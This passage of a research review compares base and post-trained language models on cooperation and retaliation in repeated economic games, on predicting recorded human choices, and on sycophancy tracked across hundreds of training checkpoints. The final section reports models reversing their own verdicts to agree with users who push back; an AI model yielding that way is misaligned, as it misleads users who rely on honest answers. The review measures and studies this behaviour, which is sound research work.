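|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.8% | 57.2% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| After SFT | 43.2% | 33.7% | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| After preference or reward training | 42.2% | 31.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% |

In the public-goods game, contributing becomes more costly from left to right, and only the post-trained models contributed much less as it did. In the donation game, the donor's cost doesn't depend on the benefit to others, so a selfish player would ignore changes in that benefit. The post-trained models responded a little to these changes, and the base models on average didn't respond.

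The post-trained models gave less than the base models and earned fewer points on average in both games, because each player lost more from the others giving less than it saved by keeping its own points.

The traveler's dilemma is an exception. High claims are the cooperative choice in this game, since both players do well if neither undercuts the other. On a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed claim) to 100 (the highest), base models claimed about 40 on average, SFT models 67 and the final models 62.

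### A cooperative habit or a favorite label?

The base models contributed nearly 60% of the time on average in the public-goods game, but five of the seven contributed either almost always or seldom. Only the base models of Zephyr and InternLM2 contributed at moderate rates, and those rates hardly changed with the payoffs. The next table shows averages over the four payoff settings in each game, again with forty visible rounds. "Final" means after preference or reward training.

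| Lineage | Public goods: base | SFT | Final | Donation: base | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% | 89% | 14% | 6% |
| Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% | 48% | 27% | 15% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
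| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

The fall in public-goods contributions came entirely from the first three lineages, whose base models contributed almost every time. Their average fell from 99% to 37% after SFT and to 23% by the end of post-training. In the other four lineages, the average rose from 28% to 38% and then to 47% over the same stages. Post-training reduced giving more consistently in the donation game, where five of the seven lineages gave clearly less after SFT.

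A base model that nearly always contributes may be generous or may just prefer a label or a position in the list. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. They called the options A and B, varied which came first and which was cooperative, and told the model whether each player cared about its own gain or the common gain. The base version of Llama 3 8B responded mainly to the order of the labels, while the Instruct version responded about equally to the order and the stated preferences.

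A model that cooperates about half the time can also be following a fixed rule. In the main prisoner's dilemma test by Herr and colleagues, Llama 3 8B chose the cooperative action exactly half the time when it answered without reasoning, but it chose A in 75% of cases regardless of whether A meant cooperating or defecting. This was apparently the assistant version, since it also reacted to the stated preferences, so post-training doesn't fully remove the problem. A model that always picks the first option will score 50% if the cooperative option comes first half the time, and 100% if it always comes first.

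SmolLM2's base model fits this pattern. It cooperated at least 99% of the time in the five symmetric two-option games, but in the traveler's dilemma it claimed only about 4 on the 100-point scale, near the uncooperative extreme. *The Memory Curse*, whose methods *CoopShift* partly reuses, used the label A0 for contributing in the public-goods game and A3 for the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma. If *CoopShift* ordered its labels the same way, a model that always picked the first label would appear very cooperative in the public-goods game and very uncooperative in the traveler's dilemma. The base models of DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 show a weaker version of the same contrast. A preference for the first label may also explain why post-training seemed to increase cooperation only in the traveler's dilemma.

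Two other base models clearly responded to the rules. OLMo 3's base model volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering required a small sacrifice and 30% when it required a large one. Both it and the Qwen3 base model behind Nemotron-Cascade almost never donated in the donation game, where giving always lowers the donor's payoff, but nearly always joined the project in the assurance game, where joining is worthwhile if others join. This ability to respond to the rules may come partly from instruction data in mid-training.

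The OLMo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade lineages offer better evidence about the memory curse than base models that do not respond to the game. OLMo 3's base model gained 1.7 points of cooperation with the longer history, while its SFT version lost 13.5 points and its DPO version lost 8.9. In Nemotron-Cascade, the loss grew from 6.0 points to 10.9 and then 19.7. Post-training therefore appears to create the curse in OLMo 3 and amplify it in Nemotron-Cascade. InternLM2 is a counterexample, because its base model lost 7.6 points and its post-trained versions lost less than 3.

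Instruction-following may explain part of the decline in cooperation after SFT. The *CoopShift* prompt told players to maximize their long-run points, an instruction that may have little effect on a base model. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, found that adding "Maximize your own number of points" to a neutral prompt was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost always. An SFT model in *CoopShift* may have defected for the same reason, even though sustained cooperation would have earned more points in the long run.

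### Single decisions and later training

The belief that preference training makes models nice has slightly more support in single decisions than in repeated play. In one-shot public-goods games, the final checkpoints in *CoopShift* contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the SFT checkpoints, but in repeated play they contributed 0.8 points less often. In the volunteer's dilemma, the final checkpoints volunteered 2.7 points more often in one-shot games and 7.3 points less often in repeated play, and all seven lineages shifted in this direction. Results for the other games varied more between lineages. Someone who tested only isolated choices could therefore conclude that preference training had made a model more cooperative, and miss the opposite effect in longer interactions.

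Training after RLHF can restore cooperation. The researchers also tested four later Nemotron-Cascade checkpoints, each taken after another round of reinforcement learning. The table shows averages across the same six games as before, with slightly different payoff settings.

| Checkpoint | Cooperation with forty visible rounds | Change from two to forty rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.5% | −6.4 points |
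| SFT | 45.8% | −10.6 points |
| RLHF | 38.7% | −19.9 points |
| Instruction-following | 55.9% | −11.7 points |
| Mathematics | 57.5% | −11.6 points |
| Programming | 55.5% | −7.5 points |
| Software repair | 54.3% | −10.4 points |

The model's cooperation rate fell sharply during post-training and then recovered, so the last checkpoint cooperates at almost the same rate as the base model. Comparing only those two would suggest that post-training had no effect. The recovery came when the developers rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, a task with no obvious connection to cooperation.

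Training on mathematics changed little in this lineage. In DeepSeekMath, though, contributions to the public good fell from 36% to 4% during the reinforcement learning stage. The fall must be a side effect, perhaps of a more calculating style of reasoning. We can't tell from two lineages with different results how common such side effects are.

### What self-play mixes together

When copies of a model play one another, the cooperation rate reflects how the model treats its partner and how the partner treats it in return. Suppose a model cooperates 95% of the time after its partner has cooperated and 50% of the time after its partner has defected. If x is its long-run cooperation rate against a copy of itself, then

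x = 0.95x + 0.5(1 − x)

which gives x = 91%. If the model forgives only 10% of defections, the rate falls to 67%. If it also cooperates slightly less after cooperation, 90% of the time instead of 95%, the rate falls to 50%.

Small differences in a model's responses can therefore become large differences in self-play. Against a partner that always cooperated, the first two versions would both cooperate 95% of the time. Post-training could have reduced cooperation by making models less forgiving, quicker to defect first, or both, and the averages in *CoopShift* don't show which.

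Experiments with mixed groups confirm that a model's cooperation depends on its partners. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4o in a public-goods game with two copies of o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-4o began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 20%. Over ten rounds GPT-4o contributed less and o1 more, and the group's contribution rate ended below 50%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos likewise found that one partner that kept defecting could end cooperation by much larger models.

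Giving different checkpoints the same record of earlier games removes the partner's influence. *CoopShift* did this with SFT and final checkpoints in public-goods games. It gave the models either the rules and a record of earlier games or the rules alone, and told them either that the game would probably continue or that this was the last round. The table shows how much less often the models contributed when they could see the record.

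| Instruction | After SFT | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Game probably continues | 16.3 points less | 22.0 points less |
| Last round | 15.7 points less | 12.0 points less |

In the last round, keeping a point earns more than contributing it regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, so a player who cared only about points would ignore the record. The models still contributed less when they saw the record, which is consistent with retaliation. But the record also included the player's own past choices, and a model that just repeated those would give a similar result. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may itself have affected contributions.

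The record affected the final checkpoints more when the game continued and less in the last round, but this reversal may be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The test didn't include base models, so it can't show whether SFT created the response.

A second test gave all three checkpoints scripted records of past play, such as one in which nobody had ever cooperated and one in which the partners had cooperated and the player had not. Models took less from the common pool when told that the game would continue than when told that it was ending. This increase in restraint was 6 points in base models, 14 after SFT and 25 after the final stage. Post-training thus made models more sensitive to the future in that game, though not consistently in the others. The published results average over all the scripts, so they don't show how models at each stage respond to a partner's defection.

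### Retaliation and forgiveness

Average cooperation is a poor measure of retaliation, because a model that never meets a defector has nothing to retaliate against. Pal and colleagues measured retaliation separately by describing the previous round and asking for the next move. They used the neutral labels L and R and asked each question 50 times. The table shows how often four of the five models cooperated on the next move.

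| Model | Both had cooperated | Only the partner had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

The fifth model, GPT-5, behaved much like Claude, but cooperated only about half the time after it had exploited its partner.

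All these models tend to retaliate against a partner who has just exploited them, though Llama sometimes cooperates anyway. They differ mostly in how they respond to mutual defection, after which Claude always returns to cooperation and GPT-4o never does. If two copies of the same model followed these rules, a single defection would permanently end cooperation between copies of GPT-4o, while copies of Claude would take turns exploiting each other.

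None of this was visible when the models played each other in games of at least ten rounds. No model defected first, so every pair cooperated in every round. GPT-4o, which never returns to cooperation after its partner defects, therefore behaved the same as the more forgiving Llama.

Showing a model more of the game's history can also make it more or less forgiving, depending on the model. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude defected even after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. Llama became more lenient and cooperated unless its partner had exploited it twice in a row, as a player of tit-for-two-tats would.

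Earlier work also found unforgiving play. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) paired GPT-4 with an agent that defected once and then cooperated, and *The Memory Curse* cites it as evidence that models often fail to forgive a defection. Fontana and colleagues, by contrast, found GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 quite forgiving. The difference could come from the models or from the opponents, since a player has less reason to treat any one defection as hostile when the other agent defects at random.

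These studies tested only finished assistants, so they can't show whether retaliation comes from pretraining or post-training. Human text contains plenty of grudges and explanations of tit-for-tat, and a base model could have learned from both. Pal and colleagues' method needs only a one-letter answer, so researchers could apply it to every checkpoint in a model's lineage, provided they also swapped the labels.

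### Reasoning reduces giving and changes punishment

Li and Shirado compared assistants with and without explicit reasoning in one-shot games. In the prisoner's dilemma and a four-player public-goods game, a model chose whether to cooperate. In two punishment games, it could pay to penalize a player who had not cooperated with it (second-party punishment) or with another player (third-party punishment). The table gives the number of cooperative or punishing choices in 100 trials, first without reasoning and then with it.

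| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in all three pairs, though DeepSeek-V3 cooperated little even without it. Reasoning also reduced second-party punishment, which is closer to retaliation than third-party punishment is. Third-party punishment fell in the first two pairs but rose slightly in the third. A model whose reasoning leads it to keep its own points may also avoid giving them up for revenge, so less cooperation doesn't necessarily come with more retaliation.

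These results could reflect the reinforcement learning that developers use to produce reasoning models, but o1 and GPT-4o may differ in other ways, and reasoning has much the same effect without any further training. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through the public-goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama 3 70B went from cooperating in every round of the prisoner's dilemma to defecting in almost every round when prompted to reason step by step. In *The Memory Curse*, removing the written reasoning often made cooperation fall less as histories grew longer.

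Some ordinary assistants therefore already tend to reason toward defection, and reinforcement learning may mainly make models reason more often and at greater length. The tendency could originally come from pretraining, since textbook analyses of the prisoner's dilemma usually conclude that a rational player defects. But reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model selfish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 100 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without extended thinking and in 96 of 100 with it.

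## Which models best predict recorded human choices

Researchers can also compare base models with assistants by showing them the record of a person's game or experiment and measuring how much probability they give to the person's next choice. This tests what a model has learned about people rather than how it plays. Two large studies from 2026 found that base models usually predict people better than the assistants trained from them. The studies disagree about simple, isolated choices, and it is unclear why post-training makes prediction worse.

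### Predicting people and acting like them

Suppose that 70% of people cooperate at a certain point in a prisoner's dilemma. If nothing else distinguishes these people, a model that gives cooperation a probability of 70% predicts their choices as well as possible. But if it plays the game itself and always picks its most probable move, it will cooperate every time. Another model might match the human average by cooperating in a random 70% of rounds and still fail to predict when people cooperate.

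Errors can also build up when a model plays the game, but not when it predicts a person's choices. Before each prediction, the model is given the person's actual choices so far, so an earlier wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones. When the model plays, its input includes its own earlier moves, and one unusual move can change the rest of the game.

Predicting a participant's choice and playing the game are almost the same task for a base model, because it continues a transcript in both cases. An assistant is trained to answer as itself, so it might give its own choice when the researcher wants the participant's, even if it could predict what the participant would do.

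### Base models predict repeated games better

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families. (The sycophancy theorem described earlier is by a different Shapira.) They used 10,050 human decisions from four kinds of game:

- bargaining, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that may shrink each round, and the person accepts or rejects each offer (1,788 decisions);
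- persuasion, in which a seller recommends a product of uncertain quality in each of 20 rounds, and the person decides whether to buy (3,180 decisions);
- negotiation over the price of one item, in which the person can accept, reject or turn to another trader (1,182 decisions);
- ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes (3,900 decisions).

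Each prompt contained the rules, the person's role and the game so far, and ended with an unfinished line of code that called for a decision. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted words, such as "accept" and "reject", as the next token. They calculated the correlation between these probabilities and people's choices. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. It is negative if the model assigns a higher probability to acceptance when people accepted less often.

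| Game | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-option games | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

The 120 pairs and four games allow 480 comparisons, but the researchers excluded more than half of them. They dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted words, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Without these filters, the base model still did better in 380 of the 480 comparisons.

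These counts don't show how accurate the predictions were. In bargaining, the best base models reached a correlation of about 0.45, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's decisions. The comparisons also aren't independent, because all the models predicted the same decisions and many came from the same developer. The paper's tiny p-values therefore overstate how certain the result is.

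In the main comparison, base models received plain text and assistants received their chat templates, so Shapira and colleagues checked whether this difference in format explained the result. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template, compared with 9.7 to 1 in the main test. Changing the instructions made little difference. Across ten wordings, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. However, when simpler endings replaced the unfinished line of code, the share of probability that base models put on permitted words fell from about 90% to below 10%.

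Everyone in these games played against language models. Participants in the first three games didn't know this, and those in the last had been told that their opponent might be artificial. Their choices may still differ from the ones people make when playing each other, because the models' offers and messages shaped each game.

### First moves, single games and lotteries

The base models' advantage depended on the history of the game. The next table separates decisions in the first round from later ones.

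| Game | Round 1: base wins | Round 1: post-trained wins | Later rounds: base wins | Later rounds: post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 | 61 | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 | 39 | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 | 30 | 31 | 8 |

In round one, only the difference in bargaining was too large to attribute to chance. In later rounds, base models were clearly better at predicting human choices in all three games.

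A base model could gain this advantage by predicting that people will repeat their earlier moves, without having learned anything about reciprocity or retaliation. That is plausible in the persuasion game, where some people may buy regularly and others seldom. The explanation is less convincing for bargaining, because acceptance ends the game. Everyone who reaches a later round has rejected every previous offer, so a model that only predicted repetition couldn't identify who will accept the next one.

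Post-trained models also predicted people's choices better when there were no earlier rounds to draw on. Shapira and colleagues tested models on about 93,000 decisions from 2,416 two-player games that people played only once. The post-trained model predicted these decisions better in 57 of 71 pairs. In another test, people chose between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). The post-trained model was the better predictor in 62 of 90 pairs.

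The result for one-shot games needs confirmation because the published figures are inconsistent. The paper's table of individual results lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for these games, yet the stated filter would have removed every pair with correlations that low.

The lottery result varies by model family, so post-training doesn't always improve predictions of simple choices, even when measured by correlation. The post-trained model had the higher correlation in every Llama and OLMo pair, but in the Qwen family the base model had the higher correlation in 21 of 32 pairs and the lower in eight.

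### A test on 26 million responses

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a much broader collection of experiments in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 participants. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and every response. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for English words and another for non-words.

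The researchers scored models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on each human response with the same logarithmic penalty that pretraining uses. A model that gives the person's choice a probability of 80% receives a penalty of 0.22, while one that gives it 20% receives 1.61. Base models had a lower average penalty than the models trained from them in almost every comparison.

The differences were small. For each experiment, Binz and colleagues divided the difference in average penalty by the standard deviation of the penalties, then averaged the results. Instruction-tuned models were worse than their base models by 0.11 standard deviations, reasoning models by 0.14 and vision models by 0.07. Psychologists usually call even an effect of 0.2 small. If the penalties followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen penalty from an instruction-tuned model would exceed one from its base model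 about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Differences between models look small partly because some human responses are much harder to predict than others, which increases the standard deviation. An effect of 0.11 can therefore be consistent, and it can matter to a researcher who simulates thousands of choices, but it doesn't mean that assistants have lost most of what their base models learned about people.

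The gap has grown in newer Qwen models, averaging 0.02 for instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that new assistants predict people worse than old ones. The researchers followed only this family across generations, and its developers could have changed both the pretraining data and the post-training methods.

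Post-training made predictions worse in every area of psychology that the researchers examined. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives average effects of 0.18 for language experiments, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. The effect was smallest for economic games, the area closest to cooperation and retaliation, even though base models predicted choices better than assistants in a large majority of the repeated-game comparisons. These results can both hold if most of the margins in those comparisons were small.

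### Why the studies disagree about simple choices

Psych-201 includes many lotteries and draws on the same human studies of repeated and one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used. The choice of experiments is therefore unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. The two studies also used different measures and gave the models different amounts of history.

An overconfident model can still have a high correlation with people's choices, as long as its probabilities rise and fall with those choices. Overconfidence greatly increases the logarithmic penalty. Suppose people choose between options A and B in four problems, and two models predict the share who choose A.

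| | People choosing A | Cautious model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 80% | 55% | 99% |
| Problem 2 | 60% | 45% | 95% |
| Problem 3 | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Problem 4 | 20% | 45% | 1% |
| Correlation with people | | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Average penalty | | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The overconfident model has a much better correlation but a much worse penalty, exceeding the 0.69 it would get by assigning each option a 50% probability. If post-training makes models overconfident, the two studies could disagree about whether an assistant or its base model better predicts choices between lotteries.

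Binz and colleagues tested whether overconfidence could explain their result. Making a model more confident without changing its most probable answer doesn't affect its accuracy, so they measured accuracy as how often that answer matched the person's, using experiments with a fixed set of options. Post-trained models were less accurate too, so overconfidence can't be the only cause. But overconfidence could still explain the disagreement about lotteries, because the test combined many kinds of experiment.

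The difference in choice history may matter more. Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery or one-shot game by itself, whereas Psych-201 presents it as part of a session. A model predicting someone's twentieth lottery choice in Psych-201 can therefore use the previous nineteen to estimate how cautious that person is. The Psych-201 results resemble those from the later rounds of the repeated games, where base models also did better.

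Evidence from an earlier model shows how much this history can help. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, studied lottery choices and choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. They estimated a limit on how well anyone could predict these choices from the problem alone, given that people answer inconsistently. Their model exceeded that limit with the whole session in the prompt, but reached only about half of it when predicting each choice separately. Researchers could test whether history explains the disagreement by scoring only the first response in each Psych-201 session.

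A third study, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), used only isolated questions. It asked models to predict how a group of people would divide among the answers to each question, and drew on 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other tasks. A score of 100 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is as good as assuming an even split. In 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered them on questions where people were most divided. The benefit disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a two-option question.

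Post-training can therefore help models predict simple choices when most people choose the same option. The study doesn't settle the disagreement over lotteries, though, because the base models' answers came from token probabilities, while the assistants' came from stated percentages.

### Approved behavior, overconfidence or persona

Shapira and colleagues attribute their results to post-training, which they argue makes models predict what people approve of instead of what people do. If judges dislike bluffing and retaliation, preference optimization will lower the probability an assistant assigns to these moves, even when it is predicting real players. People may follow norms more closely when a game has no history, in which case the same bias would improve predictions.

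This explanation fits the contrast between first moves and later rounds, but the direct evidence for it is weak. The researchers compared predictions for one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. But the equilibrium reflects rational self-interest, which can differ from what judges approve of. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in equilibrium, whereas judges who reward cooperative and fair conduct would presumably prefer cooperation. The higher correlation is therefore not evidence that post-training shifted predictions toward conduct that judges approve of.

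In a better test, judges would rate each available move, and the researchers would then check whether post-trained models overestimate how often people make the approved ones. They could also measure this separately after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after preference optimization. Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that preference optimization doesn't always make prediction worse. The table shows their scores for three sizes of OLMo-2.

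| Parameters | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the scores of the two larger models and lowered the score of the smallest. The drop in scores from the base models to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) models is harder to interpret because the method of reading predictions also changed. These results come from isolated questions, so DPO could still harm predictions in repeated games.

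Overconfidence, a simpler explanation, probably accounts for some of the loss, but it can't easily explain the largest changes in repeated games. Hu and colleagues estimated that the narrower distributions of post-trained models reduced their scores by 1.74 points, while other effects of post-training, probably including better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46. In bargaining, the correlation between predictions and decisions fell from 0.39 for the Llama 3.1 70B base model to −0.27 for its assistant. If post-training had only made the model more confident, it would still rate the same offers as more acceptable than others, and the correlation would be unlikely to turn negative.

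Another possible explanation is that assistant models can still predict people's choices but answer as the assistant persona instead. Hu and colleagues found that assistants predicted people far better when asked to state percentages than when the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters. With the letter method, many assistants did worse than predicting an even split. With stated percentages, the Llama 3.1 70B assistant scored 16.6, compared with 1.2 for its base model. Post-training had evidently not removed the assistant's ability to predict people's choices, and the other two studies could have underestimated this ability because they read only token probabilities.

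But changing the instructions doesn't remove the problem. When Shapira and colleagues told models to predict what a participant had decided, base models still predicted better in 105 of 108 comparisons. Binz and colleagues added facts such as the participant's age, education and nationality to the prompt, and predictions changed by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. If the assistant persona is responsible, it affects token probabilities even when the prompt clearly asks about someone else.

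Post-training could also make a model worse at using the information in its prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current post-training can weaken "in-context steerability", the ability to adjust predictions to a particular user or task from the prompt. An assistant with this weakness could predict a typical first move well but fail to learn from the person's later moves. This would explain the reversal between early and late rounds even if approval played no role. None of the studies distinguishes this explanation from the others, and several could be true at once.

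### Fine-tuning on human choices

Fine-tuning can also improve predictions of human behavior. In 2024, Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contained 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They computed the training loss only on the human responses, so the model didn't learn to write instructions or descriptions of the tasks. The parameters they added for fine-tuning amounted to 0.15% of the number in the base model.

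Centaur had an average penalty of 0.44 on participants it had not seen in training, compared with 0.58 for the base model. This means the geometric mean probability of a person's actual response rose from 56% to 64%. Centaur also predicted responses better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available for comparison.

The improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The next table shows average penalties for a known task with a new story, a task with an added option, and logical reasoning, which was not in the training data.

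| Test | Base model | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| New story | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Additional option | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.92 | 1.65 |

Binz and colleagues (2026) found that Centaur improved predictions on new Psych-201 tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the size of the loss from ordinary post-training.

The content of the training data matters, as the theory of SFT implies. Three other Llama models, fine-tuned for instructions, reasoning or general use, predicted Psych-101 no better than the base model. Centaur was trained to reproduce the choices of experiment participants, including their errors and disagreements, whereas an assistant learns from demonstrators who try to give good answers. Models trained with *Spectrum Tuning*, a post-training method designed to preserve varied answers, also usually matched or exceeded their base models on measures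 of steerability and variety.

Centaur's success at predicting human choices doesn't necessarily mean that it reaches decisions through human-like cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes this argument and adds that any evaluation of a fine-tuned model must examine its training data closely.

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur could act like people. They had it complete three experiments with its own earlier responses in the prompt. In a task where participants learn which choices lead to rewards, some people repeat choices that earned rewards before, others plan using the structure of the task, and others combine the two. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same range of strategies. This is stronger evidence of human-like behavior than predicting one choice at a time, but it comes from only a few tasks. Psych-101 consisted mainly of experiments on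 learning and individual decisions, so it is less certain that Centaur would conform or retaliate as people do.

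## Sycophancy followed through whole training histories

Most of the comparisons so far use only a few checkpoints per lineage. Comparing a model before and after training can show that a habit changed but not when, and it can miss changes that cancel out, such as the fall and recovery of cooperation in Nemotron-Cascade. With dozens of checkpoints, researchers can see when a habit first appears, what the developer was training the model on at the time, and whether the habit persists in the same form or later training replaces it with a similar one. So far they have done this mainly for sycophancy. In most lineages, the model yields to users before post-training begins, but a released model's own post-training largely determines which questions it yields on.

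### Dating the habit with 741 checkpoints

Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them saved during pretraining. Each test begins with a short first-person account, such as someone describing how they put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether the action was morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves and run every account with both verdicts. The user then states an opinion, only expresses doubt ("Are you sure?"), or neutrally mentions having looked at the question again. The researchers read the model's second verdict from the probabilities it assigns to the two verdict words.

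Planting the first verdict gives every checkpoint the same position to defend. The neutral remark shows how often the model would have changed the verdict anyway, so that

capitulation = reversal rate after an opposing opinion − reversal rate after the neutral remark

In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, when data containing instructions entered the mix. The published rates imply that reversals after an opposing opinion rose from about 70% to 91%, while reversals after the neutral remark fell from 46% to about 32%. So roughly three fifths of the increase came from more reversals after an opposing opinion, and the rest from fewer reversals after the neutral remark. Capitulation to bare doubt rose 2,000 steps later, from about zero to 0.17.

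The instruction data had little effect on how the model responded to an opinion stated before it had answered. Changing the user's stated verdict in a single message shifted the probability of "wrong" by about two thirds, both before and after the data was added. When the assistant had already given a verdict in the conversation, the same change shifted the probability by 42 percentage points before and 86 after. OLMo 3 apparently learned from ordinary text to defer to a stated opinion, and from mid-training to drop a verdict it had already given. This resembles the distinction that Yao and colleagues draw between deference and capitulation, except that here capitulation appears before post-training.

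The jump could also mean that the model had learned how conversations work. It appears only when the prompt uses plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because early checkpoints fail the comprehension test when given a chat template. A model that doesn't understand that the second user message is a reply to the assistant can't meaningfully yield to it.

Other lineages have different histories. K2-Horizon 3.7B already deferred and capitulated at its first public checkpoint, and showed no sustained trend over 53 checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training. In Apertus 8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland, capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Apertus's pretraining data also included instruction-style text, so such text doesn't always produce the habit. The text's share of the mix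 or its timing might matter, but Huang and Cai can't separate these from the other differences between the lineages.

Post-training then increased capitulation in some lineages and reduced it in others, with a median change of 0.11 across 29 lineages. The direction can depend on the subject. The Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B capitulated less than its base model on moral accounts, but more on a second set of questions about whether factual claims were true. The table shows capitulation on the factual claims for four base models and the assistants built from them. "Think" models are trained to reason before answering, but here they had to answer without reasoning first.

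| Base model | Capitulation in the base model | Capitulation in its assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | Tülu 3: 0.12; Meta's Instruct: 0.22; Hermes 3: 0.25 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39 | Instruct: 0.50; Think: 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.20 | Tülu 3: 0.13; Meta's Instruct: 0.09; Hermes 3: 0.16 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.35 | Instruct: 0.29; Think: 0.33 |

Post-training increased capitulation in all five of the smaller assistants and reduced it in all five of the larger ones. Results were similar with chat templates, although two of the larger assistants then capitulated slightly more than their base models. De Marez and colleagues also found that post-training protected larger models better, so a result from a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters may not hold for one ten times larger.

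### The same amount on different questions

Suppose a base model and two assistants built from it, A and B, are tested on ten questions.

| Checkpoint | Questions on which it yields | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| Assistant A after SFT | 4, 5, 6, 9 | 40% |
| Assistant A as released | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 40% |
| Assistant B as released | 2, 7, 9, 10 | 40% |

The average amount of yielding stayed the same after pretraining, but post-training changed which questions produced it. Of the four questions out of ten on which assistant A yields, it shares only one with the base model and one with assistant B, no more than expected by chance (two random sets of four out of ten share 1.6 on average). It shares three with its own SFT checkpoint.

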